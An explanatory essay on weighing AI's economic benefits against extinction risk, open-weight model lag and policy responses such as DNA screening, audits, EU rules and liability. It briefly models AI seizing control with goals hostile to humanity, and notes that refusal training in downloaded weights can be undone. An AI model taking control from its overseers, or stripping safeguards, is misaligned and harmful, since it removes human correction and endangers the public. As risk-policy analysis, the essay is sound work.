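In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) considers a much more powerful technology, an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone, and asks how long they should use it. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

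The stopping rule depends on v, the value of a year of life measured in years of a person's own consumption. Another year of AI costs δ × v in expected loss of life and gains g in consumption. People should therefore continue while δv is less than g, and stop when:

v = g/δ

Jones puts v, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, at about 6 for the average American. Economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and benefit less from another dollar.

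How quickly v rises depends on risk aversion, γ. With γ = 1, wellbeing follows the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. With γ = 2, wellbeing is u = 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Wellbeing today is therefore 6 and can't exceed 7, so no increase in consumption could raise it by more than a sixth.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and δ is 1%. People should then stop when v reaches 10. In the logarithmic case, v = 6 + ln(c), so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or 55, which takes 40 years. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%:

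| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use if δ = 1% | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use if δ = 2% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At δ = 2%, the ratio g/δ is 5, which is below the average American's v of 6, so people should never start using AI. A difference of one percentage point in δ, a number that Jones admits is "completely made up", is enough to change the recommendation from accepting a one-in-three risk of human extinction to banning AI immediately. He uses the model to show which assumptions matter, and doesn't claim to know whether AI should be shut down.

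Under the same rule, if a new generation of agents permanently raised consumption by 0.5%, the average American should accept at most a chance of extinction of roughly 1 in 1,200 in return (0.5% divided by 6). Current agents could hardly cause extinction by themselves, but a developer that believed a release came close to this level of risk could not justify the release by economic growth alone.

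### Why longer lives raise the acceptable risk

In Jones's model, extra money loses much of its value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't. In a second version of the model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With γ = 2 and growth of 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. If AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Without longer lives, even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

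A short calculation explains most of the difference. Jones discounts each person's yearly wellbeing by 1% a year plus the death rate, which is 1% without AI and 0.5% with it. If yearly wellbeing stays constant, its total value is proportional to 1/(1% + 1%) = 50 without AI and 1/(1% + 0.5%) ≈ 67 with it. Since 50 is 75% of 67, society should accept a risk of extinction of up to 25% for the longer lives, even if nobody becomes richer.

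This is the strongest economic argument for taking risks with AI in medicine, but it assumes an enormous benefit. Even many successful drugs would add far less than a century to the average life. An estimate of a dangerous system's benefit should also count only the years of life it adds beyond what specialised tools or restricted agents could deliver.

In Jones's model, if AI reduced the death rate from 1% to 0.99%, life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 101, and society should accept a 0.5% chance of extinction for that extra year. Many people would refuse, because they see human extinction as worse than the sum of 8 billion deaths. Jones acknowledges that his model treats the death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad. People who see extinction as much worse should set a stricter limit on the risk.

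Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk in the model. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, reducing the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% lowers the acceptable risk with γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from counting the additional people who would be alive if fewer died and the birth rate stayed the same. Someone who cares about how well people live, but not how many there are, would have less reason to accept the risk.

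### A much lower tolerance for risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions. They divide the chance of catastrophe into steps:

P(catastrophe) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes control, p₃ that its goals conflict with human survival from the start, and p₄ that initially good goals go wrong later and can't be corrected. If all four are 50%, the total is about 19%. The formula leaves out deliberate misuse, which would add to the total, but it shows why people with similar overall estimates may disagree about what to do. Someone worried about p₂ would try to keep people in control, while someone who thinks a takeover is inevitable would concentrate on p₃ and p₄.

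They then calculate the immediate extinction risk that a benevolent planner, choosing for all humanity, would accept for faster growth. With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would accept a risk of 45% in the logarithmic case, but only 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5. The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, apparently because the probability 0.0028 was written as a percentage. With risk aversion of 2, the limit falls to about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's limits at the same risk aversion.

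Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much people still have to gain from greater wealth. Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at the level of consumption needed to survive. Their results fit a starting consumption about 47,000 times that level, a number that looks like a yearly income in dollars. With risk aversion of 1.5, people would already have more than 99.5% of the wellbeing that unlimited wealth could bring. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million to someone who spends $40,000 a year. Jones uses 6 years of consumption, and Clancy's assumptions imply 2.

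The extremely low limits therefore depend on valuing life far more highly than Jones does, so they are weak evidence that AI's benefits can't justify even a tiny risk. Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion, that the world should spend much more on AI safety, doesn't depend on such extreme values. Their planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk even in the logarithmic case, where extra wealth remains valuable.

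### Adopting a technology gradually

These calculations mostly compare using a technology with not using it, but society can also learn about the danger as it goes along. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* and find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually at an increasing pace. In Jones's summary of an earlier version of their argument, delay can be best when some of the harm is irreversible.

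An example with invented numbers shows why. An agent would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that it has a dangerous flaw. After a year, people will know whether it has the flaw, even if nobody has released it. If they wait, they lose the first year's benefit and release only a safe agent, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 90 = 81. If they release it immediately, they can withdraw it after a year if it turns out to be dangerous:

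| Harm done in the first year by a flawed agent | Expected gain from immediate release | Expected gain from waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40, because the damage can be repaired | 90 + 0.1 × (10 − 40) = 87 | 81 |
| 400, because it can't | 90 + 0.1 × (10 − 400) = 51 | 81 |

The chance of a flaw is the same in both rows, but waiting is better only in the second, where withdrawing the agent comes too late. A leaked database or an epidemic fits that row better than a faulty app does.

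Delaying an agent's release is less useful if problems appear only when many people use it, as with failures that occur once in a million tasks. This is a reason to expand access in stages instead of keeping the agent in the laboratory until someone has proved it safe. The early stages should be limited to uses where a failure would do limited damage, because otherwise learning about a danger could do as much harm as ignoring it.

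Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth from a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, if the possible damage is large and increases with the technology's productivity. An agent that does a thousand times as much work could also do a thousand times as much harm before anyone discovers a flaw. Zuckerberg, by contrast, argues for speed on the assumption that the greater the benefits, the more is lost with each month of delay. Which effect is larger depends on whether the harm grows in step with the benefit. Harm might grow this way for an agent with access to bank or hospital systems, but probably not for one that searches for proofs.

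Gradual adoption may be the wrong response to ordinary harms. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) finds that making companies liable after harm occurs works better in many scenarios than restricting them in advance. Liability lets developers use what they know about their own systems, and it doesn't hold back products that turn out to be safe. But it can't deter a firm from risking more damage than it could pay for, and it is useless after extinction. The choice between liability and advance restrictions depends on the size of the worst plausible harm, which is the hardest quantity to estimate.

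### Risks too rare to measure

A 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone adds as much expected mortality as a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 1% of humanity. No experiment can distinguish the first risk from zero. Even with observation of the world, about 13,000 years of the time of perils would have to pass without an extinction before anyone could be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below the experts' estimate of 1 in 4,375.

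The estimates therefore come from judgment. Growiec and Prettner list published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. With a range this wide, the result of a calculation can depend mostly on whose forecast it uses, even if every step is correct. Uplift trials can improve estimates of how likely a novice is to complete a laboratory task, but they don't measure how many people would try or how far a new disease would spread.

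Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection to such calculations, but the models are still useful. They show that uncertainty about income gains matters far less than uncertainty about extinction, so another study of programmers' productivity would do little to settle the largest disagreement. The same models suggest that the benefits of agents that can't plausibly cause extinction may outweigh even serious disasters.

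### Who bears the risk

A single break-even figure also leaves out differences between people. In Jones's model with γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption, while someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times. In return for 10% growth, the poorer person should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4%, the average American up to 1.7%, and the richer person less than 0.8%. A cautious policy set by rich countries could therefore go against the interests of poor people, who have the most to gain from growth.

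This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains from AI go mainly to its owners while everyone shares the danger, poor people might get 1% growth instead of 10%. The first person's limit would then fall from 4% to 0.4%. Who gets the benefits can therefore change whether the risk is acceptable, even if total income rises by the same amount.

Jones's model implies that the rich owners of AI companies would be the most careful people in the world. Growiec and Prettner fear the reverse, because political leaders and heads of AI companies appear unusually willing to gamble. These people may also value winning a race, or being the first to build something, more than consuming more. None of the calculations accounts for whether the people who would bear the risk, but have no say in the decision, consent to it.

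### One planner and many developers

Jones's planner can switch the AI off after 4.5 years, but in reality several companies and countries would each have to stop. Growiec and Prettner describe a race among AI companies, much like the prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody can credibly promise to stop. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does. They add that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally doesn't fully fix the problem, which suggests that a hospital and a video game studio may need different rules for the same agent.

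Competition among developers can make the release of a harmful system more likely, even if they all care equally about safety. Suppose ten companies can each build a system whose risks exceed its benefits, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A single planner with the same judgment would release it only 10% of the time. Sharing test results would help, because the companies would be judging the same evidence and a release would be less likely to depend on the most optimistic of ten separate guesses.

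Rivals also affect what one company can achieve by withholding a system. If a competitor will release an equivalent system in three months, withholding it for a year delays both the benefits and the danger by only three months. The benefits and harms in Clancy's comparison both shrink to a quarter, so the break-even risk stays the same but the decision matters less. The balance changes if some users can switch to the rival's product more easily than others. If criminals switch sooner than hospitals, withholding the system could delay the benefits longer than the harm.

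## Open-weight models and controls outside the model

When a company withholds an AI system, a rival often releases a comparable model that anyone can download. The best open-weight models match restricted ones after roughly four to seven months, so limiting access mainly delays when dangerous abilities become available without safeguards. After that, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as companies that check DNA orders or laws that bind developers who would otherwise publish their models.

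### How far downloadable models trail

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which run only on their developers' servers, by working out how much earlier a closed model reached the same test score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart, so the lag looks about twice as long when judged by those release dates.

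AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview had completed in April, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

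| Estimate | What it covers | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates show no clear trend, and the two organisations use different tests. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months at most" is about right for general ability but probably a little too short for hacking.

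AISI made little effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It tested on only a few simulated networks, none of which had defenders, and it warns against applying the results beyond hacking. The comparison was also too early to show whether open-weight models would soon repeat Mythos Preview's large jump in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and a US government testing centre, found that Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, was still significantly below the newest closed ones.

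General indexes have a different weakness, because developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting firms, which can make the models perform worse.

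A downloadable model may also need expensive servers. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor catch up with the frontier within a year. A criminal group could rent servers and use a larger downloadable model as soon as it is released, so the wait for a smaller one mainly affects people who need to avoid leaving any record with a hosting company.

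### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can tighten a classifier, ban a user or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the files and run them on machines the developer can't monitor. The developer's classifiers and monitoring don't apply to those copies. Refusal training is built into the weights, but AISI notes that people who have them can often undo it easily.

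Deleting the original files doesn't help much either. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out. So if testers miss a flaw before release, copies with that flaw stay in use for as long as someone finds the model useful.

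The same permanence is partly why open-weight models are valuable. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to an outside company, and no supplier can change or discontinue it. Researchers can examine its inner workings. Open-weight models can also be very cheap. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A software team doing legitimate work would save money in the same proportion.

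### What defenders do with the delay

Many supporters of restriction see the lag as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Critics reply that the benefit of a delay depends entirely on what defenders do with it.

Delaying the release of an open-weight model can prevent some attacks even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose an ability would lead to 10 successful attacks a month once downloadable, and would be obsolete in three years. Immediate release would lead to 360 attacks. A six-month delay would prevent 60 of them. If defenders also used those six months to make half of later attacks fail, that would prevent another 150. In this invented example, preparation accounts for over two-thirds of the benefit of waiting. Honest users would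 also lose six months of access to the model, which might outweigh the benefit of preventing 60 attacks but not 210.

Seven months after Project Glasswing began, maintainers of volunteer software projects had fixed few of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Seven months is the top of AISI's estimate for the whole lag. Mozilla made much better use of its head start with Firefox.

Models that trail the frontier can threaten even Firefox. The browser's code is public, so a security fix can become visible before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Giving defenders a few months of early access to a model can't help them find flaws in code that hasn't been written yet. Getting updates to users faster would help against every later model as well.

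Biological defences take longer to build than software ones, so a delay of a few months helps most where someone has already started building them and has the money to finish.

### Marginal risk when similar models exist

A developer deciding whether to publish a model can ask what it adds to the models people can already download. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and found that an existing open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. OpenAI therefore concluded that its release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what was possible.

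This comparison is sensible because withholding a model has little effect on an attacker who can download an equivalent. It may also favour release when the new model is safer than the old one or gives defenders something they lack. The availability of similar models also reduces the benefit of release, but not always by as much as it reduces the risk. For example, a slightly better model for a rare language could matter a great deal to the people who speak it without helping an attacker.

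The opposing argument is that the first release of a more capable model can add risk even if later, equivalent releases do not. For example, three companies might be about to publish equivalent models that would raise the number of would-be attackers who succeed from 20 in 1,000 to 30. The first release would add 10 successful attacks and the other two would add none. Each company can say that its own release makes no difference because a rival would have published anyway, but if all three reason this way, the 10 attacks happen. This reasoning is sound only if the rival's model is already out or its release is nearly certain.

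Benchmark scores can also understate the added risk. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A model with no new abilities can therefore let an attacker make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money.

If a model's only equivalent is a closed model with working classifiers, publishing its weights adds whatever risk those classifiers were preventing. V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but this hardly hindered the tests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block work on exploits or attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So it makes sense to restrict a model less if it only matches models people can already download than if it matches the best closed models.

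### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing strong models, adopted a rule of this kind on 3 December 2026. It posted a summary of its systemic risk policy in its online transparency centre, as IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* reported. The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies to models it has not yet released:

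| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | It passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Staff analyse the risk against "red lines" and add safeguards, and an ethics committee approves |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | As for L2, and staff record a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

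DeepSeek also decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. Before publishing the weights, staff test the model without the online service's safeguards. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek makes the comparison area by area, so a model with mediocre overall scores could still face the strictest conditions in biology. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

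The policy is a real change in DeepSeek's stated position. In December 2025, Transformer criticised DeepSeek for releasing a model with no sign of prior safety tests. In July 2026, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that it would open even its most powerful models (АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*). DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights and has not announced that it will withhold any particular model.

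DeepSeek may rarely have to do so, because its tiers depend on how a model compares with other models, and the best open-weight ones usually trail the frontier by months. Going by AISI's results, V4-Pro would not have reached L3 for hacking. An ability can also drop from L3 to L2 when closed models improve, or to L1 when a rival publishes a stronger model, without becoming any less dangerous. DeepSeek could correct for this by setting its red lines at fixed levels of harm, but according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, it bases them mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that has only begun.

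DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. Its committee has at least seven members from the company's own teams, and outside experts are invited when necessary. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders will struggle to find out whether DeepSeek does unless it publishes its test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in the Bulgarian article, found published safety tests for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

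Alibaba and Tencent, two other Chinese companies, have released advanced models with deliberately weakened offensive hacking skills instead of withholding the models. This keeps the other benefits of open weights, but defenders also lose a tool, and someone with enough data and computing power might train the skills back in.

One company's caution doesn't stop others from releasing models that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which recommends releasing models in tiers according to demonstrated safety, found no commonly adopted standard for when developers should publish advanced models. The Chinese government could impose such a standard on the companies behind most of the leading open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider recent releases an unacceptable risk, since they could have blocked the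 releases but didn't. The article also notes that China benefited from open release, which put Chinese technology into workflows around the world.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. This screening lowers the chance of harm with little inconvenience to most scientists, because few of them order DNA that resembles a dangerous pathogen's.

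Coverage matters more than the average quality of the checks. If 95% of companies screen perfectly, screening stops 95% of attempts by attackers who choose a company at random, but none by attackers who know which companies don't screen. Laboratory machines that make DNA on the spot could create the same gap unless their makers build screening into them.

Tests have found serious weaknesses in how DNA suppliers screen orders. In 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which it ordered as a test and did not assemble into a virus. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many toxins that AI had redesigned. After an upgrade, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Nobody made these proteins, so some of the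 missed designs might have been harmless, but the study suggests that suppliers can fix such gaps once researchers find them.

The United States first tied screening to research funding. Under a 2024 framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, and new US rules followed in autumn 2026. A rule tied to grants doesn't cover private buyers, whereas a duty on every seller would. Neither kind of national rule would cover foreign suppliers, so other countries would have to adopt similar checks to close the gap.

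### Layers of defence and the UK AI Biosecurity Lab

RAND's August 2026 strategy combines limits on access to AI, screening of raw materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence. If each of the four stopped 70% of attempts and their failures were independent, 0.8% (0.3⁴) would get through.

Downloadable models weaken this arrangement because an attacker who runs one privately avoids the developer's access limits and monitoring. Only two of the four layers then remain, and 9% of attempts get through, about 11 times as many as with all four. Real layers also aren't independent, since an insider might use the same good cover story to pass an access check and a DNA supplier's customer check. The example suggests spending more on the layers that don't depend on which model an attacker uses. RAND's strategy is still a proposal, and only some of its parts exist.

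Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab might preserve more of the benefits of restricted biology models by giving scientists a secure way to use them, and it could make misuse less likely by developing better tests and safeguards. It can't control models that people have already downloaded, but it could warn developers of a model's risks before they publish it.

OpenAI and Anthropic could provide up to two-thirds of the money for a laboratory meant to keep models like theirs from helping weapon makers. Their involvement gives the lab access and expertise, but its findings would be more convincing if it published its methods and could report bad results without the companies' consent. The lab is too new to have shown that it reduces risk.

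### Outside audits under state law

An audit can reveal faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to report. It reduces the chance of harm if the developer fixes them, and it inconveniences users little unless it delays a release. SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra led OpenAI to correct a faulty variant, which suggests that outside testing can work. But that was one test, arranged with the company's cooperation, and a reluctant developer might give an auditor less time or a weaker version of the model.

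California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, disclose how they use outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the state. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is little to a company with billions in revenue, though publicity and lawsuits may hurt more. Illinois law includes outside audits. Neither state's approach has a long enough record to show whether it prevents harm.

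Developers of open-weight models can fall outside laws like California's, which applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a seventeenth of that threshold. Newer models may have used far more. But if companies keep getting similar abilities from less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the models people can download. Legislators could set thresholds by tested ability instead, but they would first have to decide who runs the tests.

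Auditors can also miss the same faults as the developer if both use the same tests. Suppose a company catches 80% of serious faults. An auditor who independently catches half of the rest reduces the share left undetected from 20% to 10%. If the auditor only repeats the company's tests, the share stays at 20%, but everyone becomes more confident in the system.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union has stronger formal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, evaluating models itself and ordering developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

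These powers could reduce the chance and size of harm, because the Commission can act after a problem appears. Withdrawing a closed model can end the danger. If the model is open-weight, the Commission can make the company take down its files but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded, so the law has to work before publication to have its full effect.

The Act treats a model as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took fewer, but the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities. Publishing the weights exempts a developer from some paperwork but not from the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

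The rules may delay access for European users, because a company that considers compliance too slow or expensive can launch elsewhere first. How much Europeans lose depends on how long they wait and whether they can use something nearly as good in the meantime. The enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet on the delays they cause or the accidents they prevent.

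### Legal liability

Legal liability gives a company a reason to take more care, and Gans found that it often works better than advance restrictions. A new EU product liability law explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under this law, injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. In the United States, courts mostly apply older rules on negligence and defective products, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test how far public nuisance law reaches.

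The main weakness of liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so it would take into account at most 1% of the harm. Compulsory insurance could make companies take more of it into account, if insurers were willing to price a risk for which they have no record.

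Open weights make liability harder to prove. An attacker may have altered the model or combined it with others, and the victims may never find out which models were involved. The EU law also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which protects volunteers and university groups. That seems fair for a small tool, but less so for a model near the frontier. Liability is therefore most useful against repeated, traceable harm, such as an agent that deletes customers' files. It compensates victims but does little to limit the size of a catastrophe.

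### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. According to the Associated Press, the companies are to "self-police" their work. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

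AI companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and 刘 reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards. But neither case shows that the accord made a difference, because OpenAI decided before the signing and Anthropic was already calling for slower development. Better evidence would be a company keeping a promise even though doing so let a rival overtake it.

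The accord could lower the chance of accidents at these six companies with little downside for users. It doesn't bind the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement with China could cover those companies. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. China described the dialogue in similar but less dramatic terms. So far the talks concern communication, and neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build or publish.

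An incident channel between two countries could do more to limit the damage from a disaster than to prevent one. If agents spread from one country's networks to the other's, an early warning would help defenders contain them and might keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The channel would be useless if officials hid an incident out of embarrassment.

A limit on publishing the most dangerous models would do more, because it would lengthen the lag, now a few months, after which most restrictions stop working. The two countries could start with a shared test for biology, since neither gains from an epidemic that spreads across borders. They would have more trouble agreeing on hacking, since both governments may want the ability themselves. China also benefits commercially from open release and would probably ask for something in return, such as easier access to American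 chips, which would conflict with Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead.

| Choice | What it mainly changes | Status in December 2026 | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's limits on open weights | Lowers the chance of harm, at the cost of some open use | Company policy since 3 December | None yet, and no announced case of a withheld model |
| DNA-order screening | Lowers the chance of a biological attack, with little benefit lost | New US rules from autumn 2026 | Mixed: tests found large gaps, and an upgrade repaired many of those in the software |
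| RAND's layered strategy | Lowers the chance of harm, with a cost that depends on the layers | Proposal, with some parts in place | Sound in principle, but untested as a whole |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | Could reduce both the chance of harm and the benefit lost | Government funding and company commitments | Too new to judge |
| Outside audits under state law | Lower the chance of harm if developers fix the faults | California disclosure law in force, audits also part of Illinois law | Individual outside tests have found faults, but the laws have little record |
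| EU powers over general-purpose models | Lower the chance and size of harm, with possible delays for users | Enforceable since August 2026 | Little so far, and withdrawal can't recover copies |
| Legal liability | Lowers the chance of traceable harm and compensates victims | New EU law from 9 December, mostly older rules in the US | Good theoretical case for ordinary harm, weak for catastrophes |
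| White House accord | Could lower the chance of accidents at six companies | Signed, voluntary and unenforceable | No clear effect yet |
| US–China talks | Could limit the size of an incident, and later its chance | Incident channel and dialogue announced, no limits on models | None yet |
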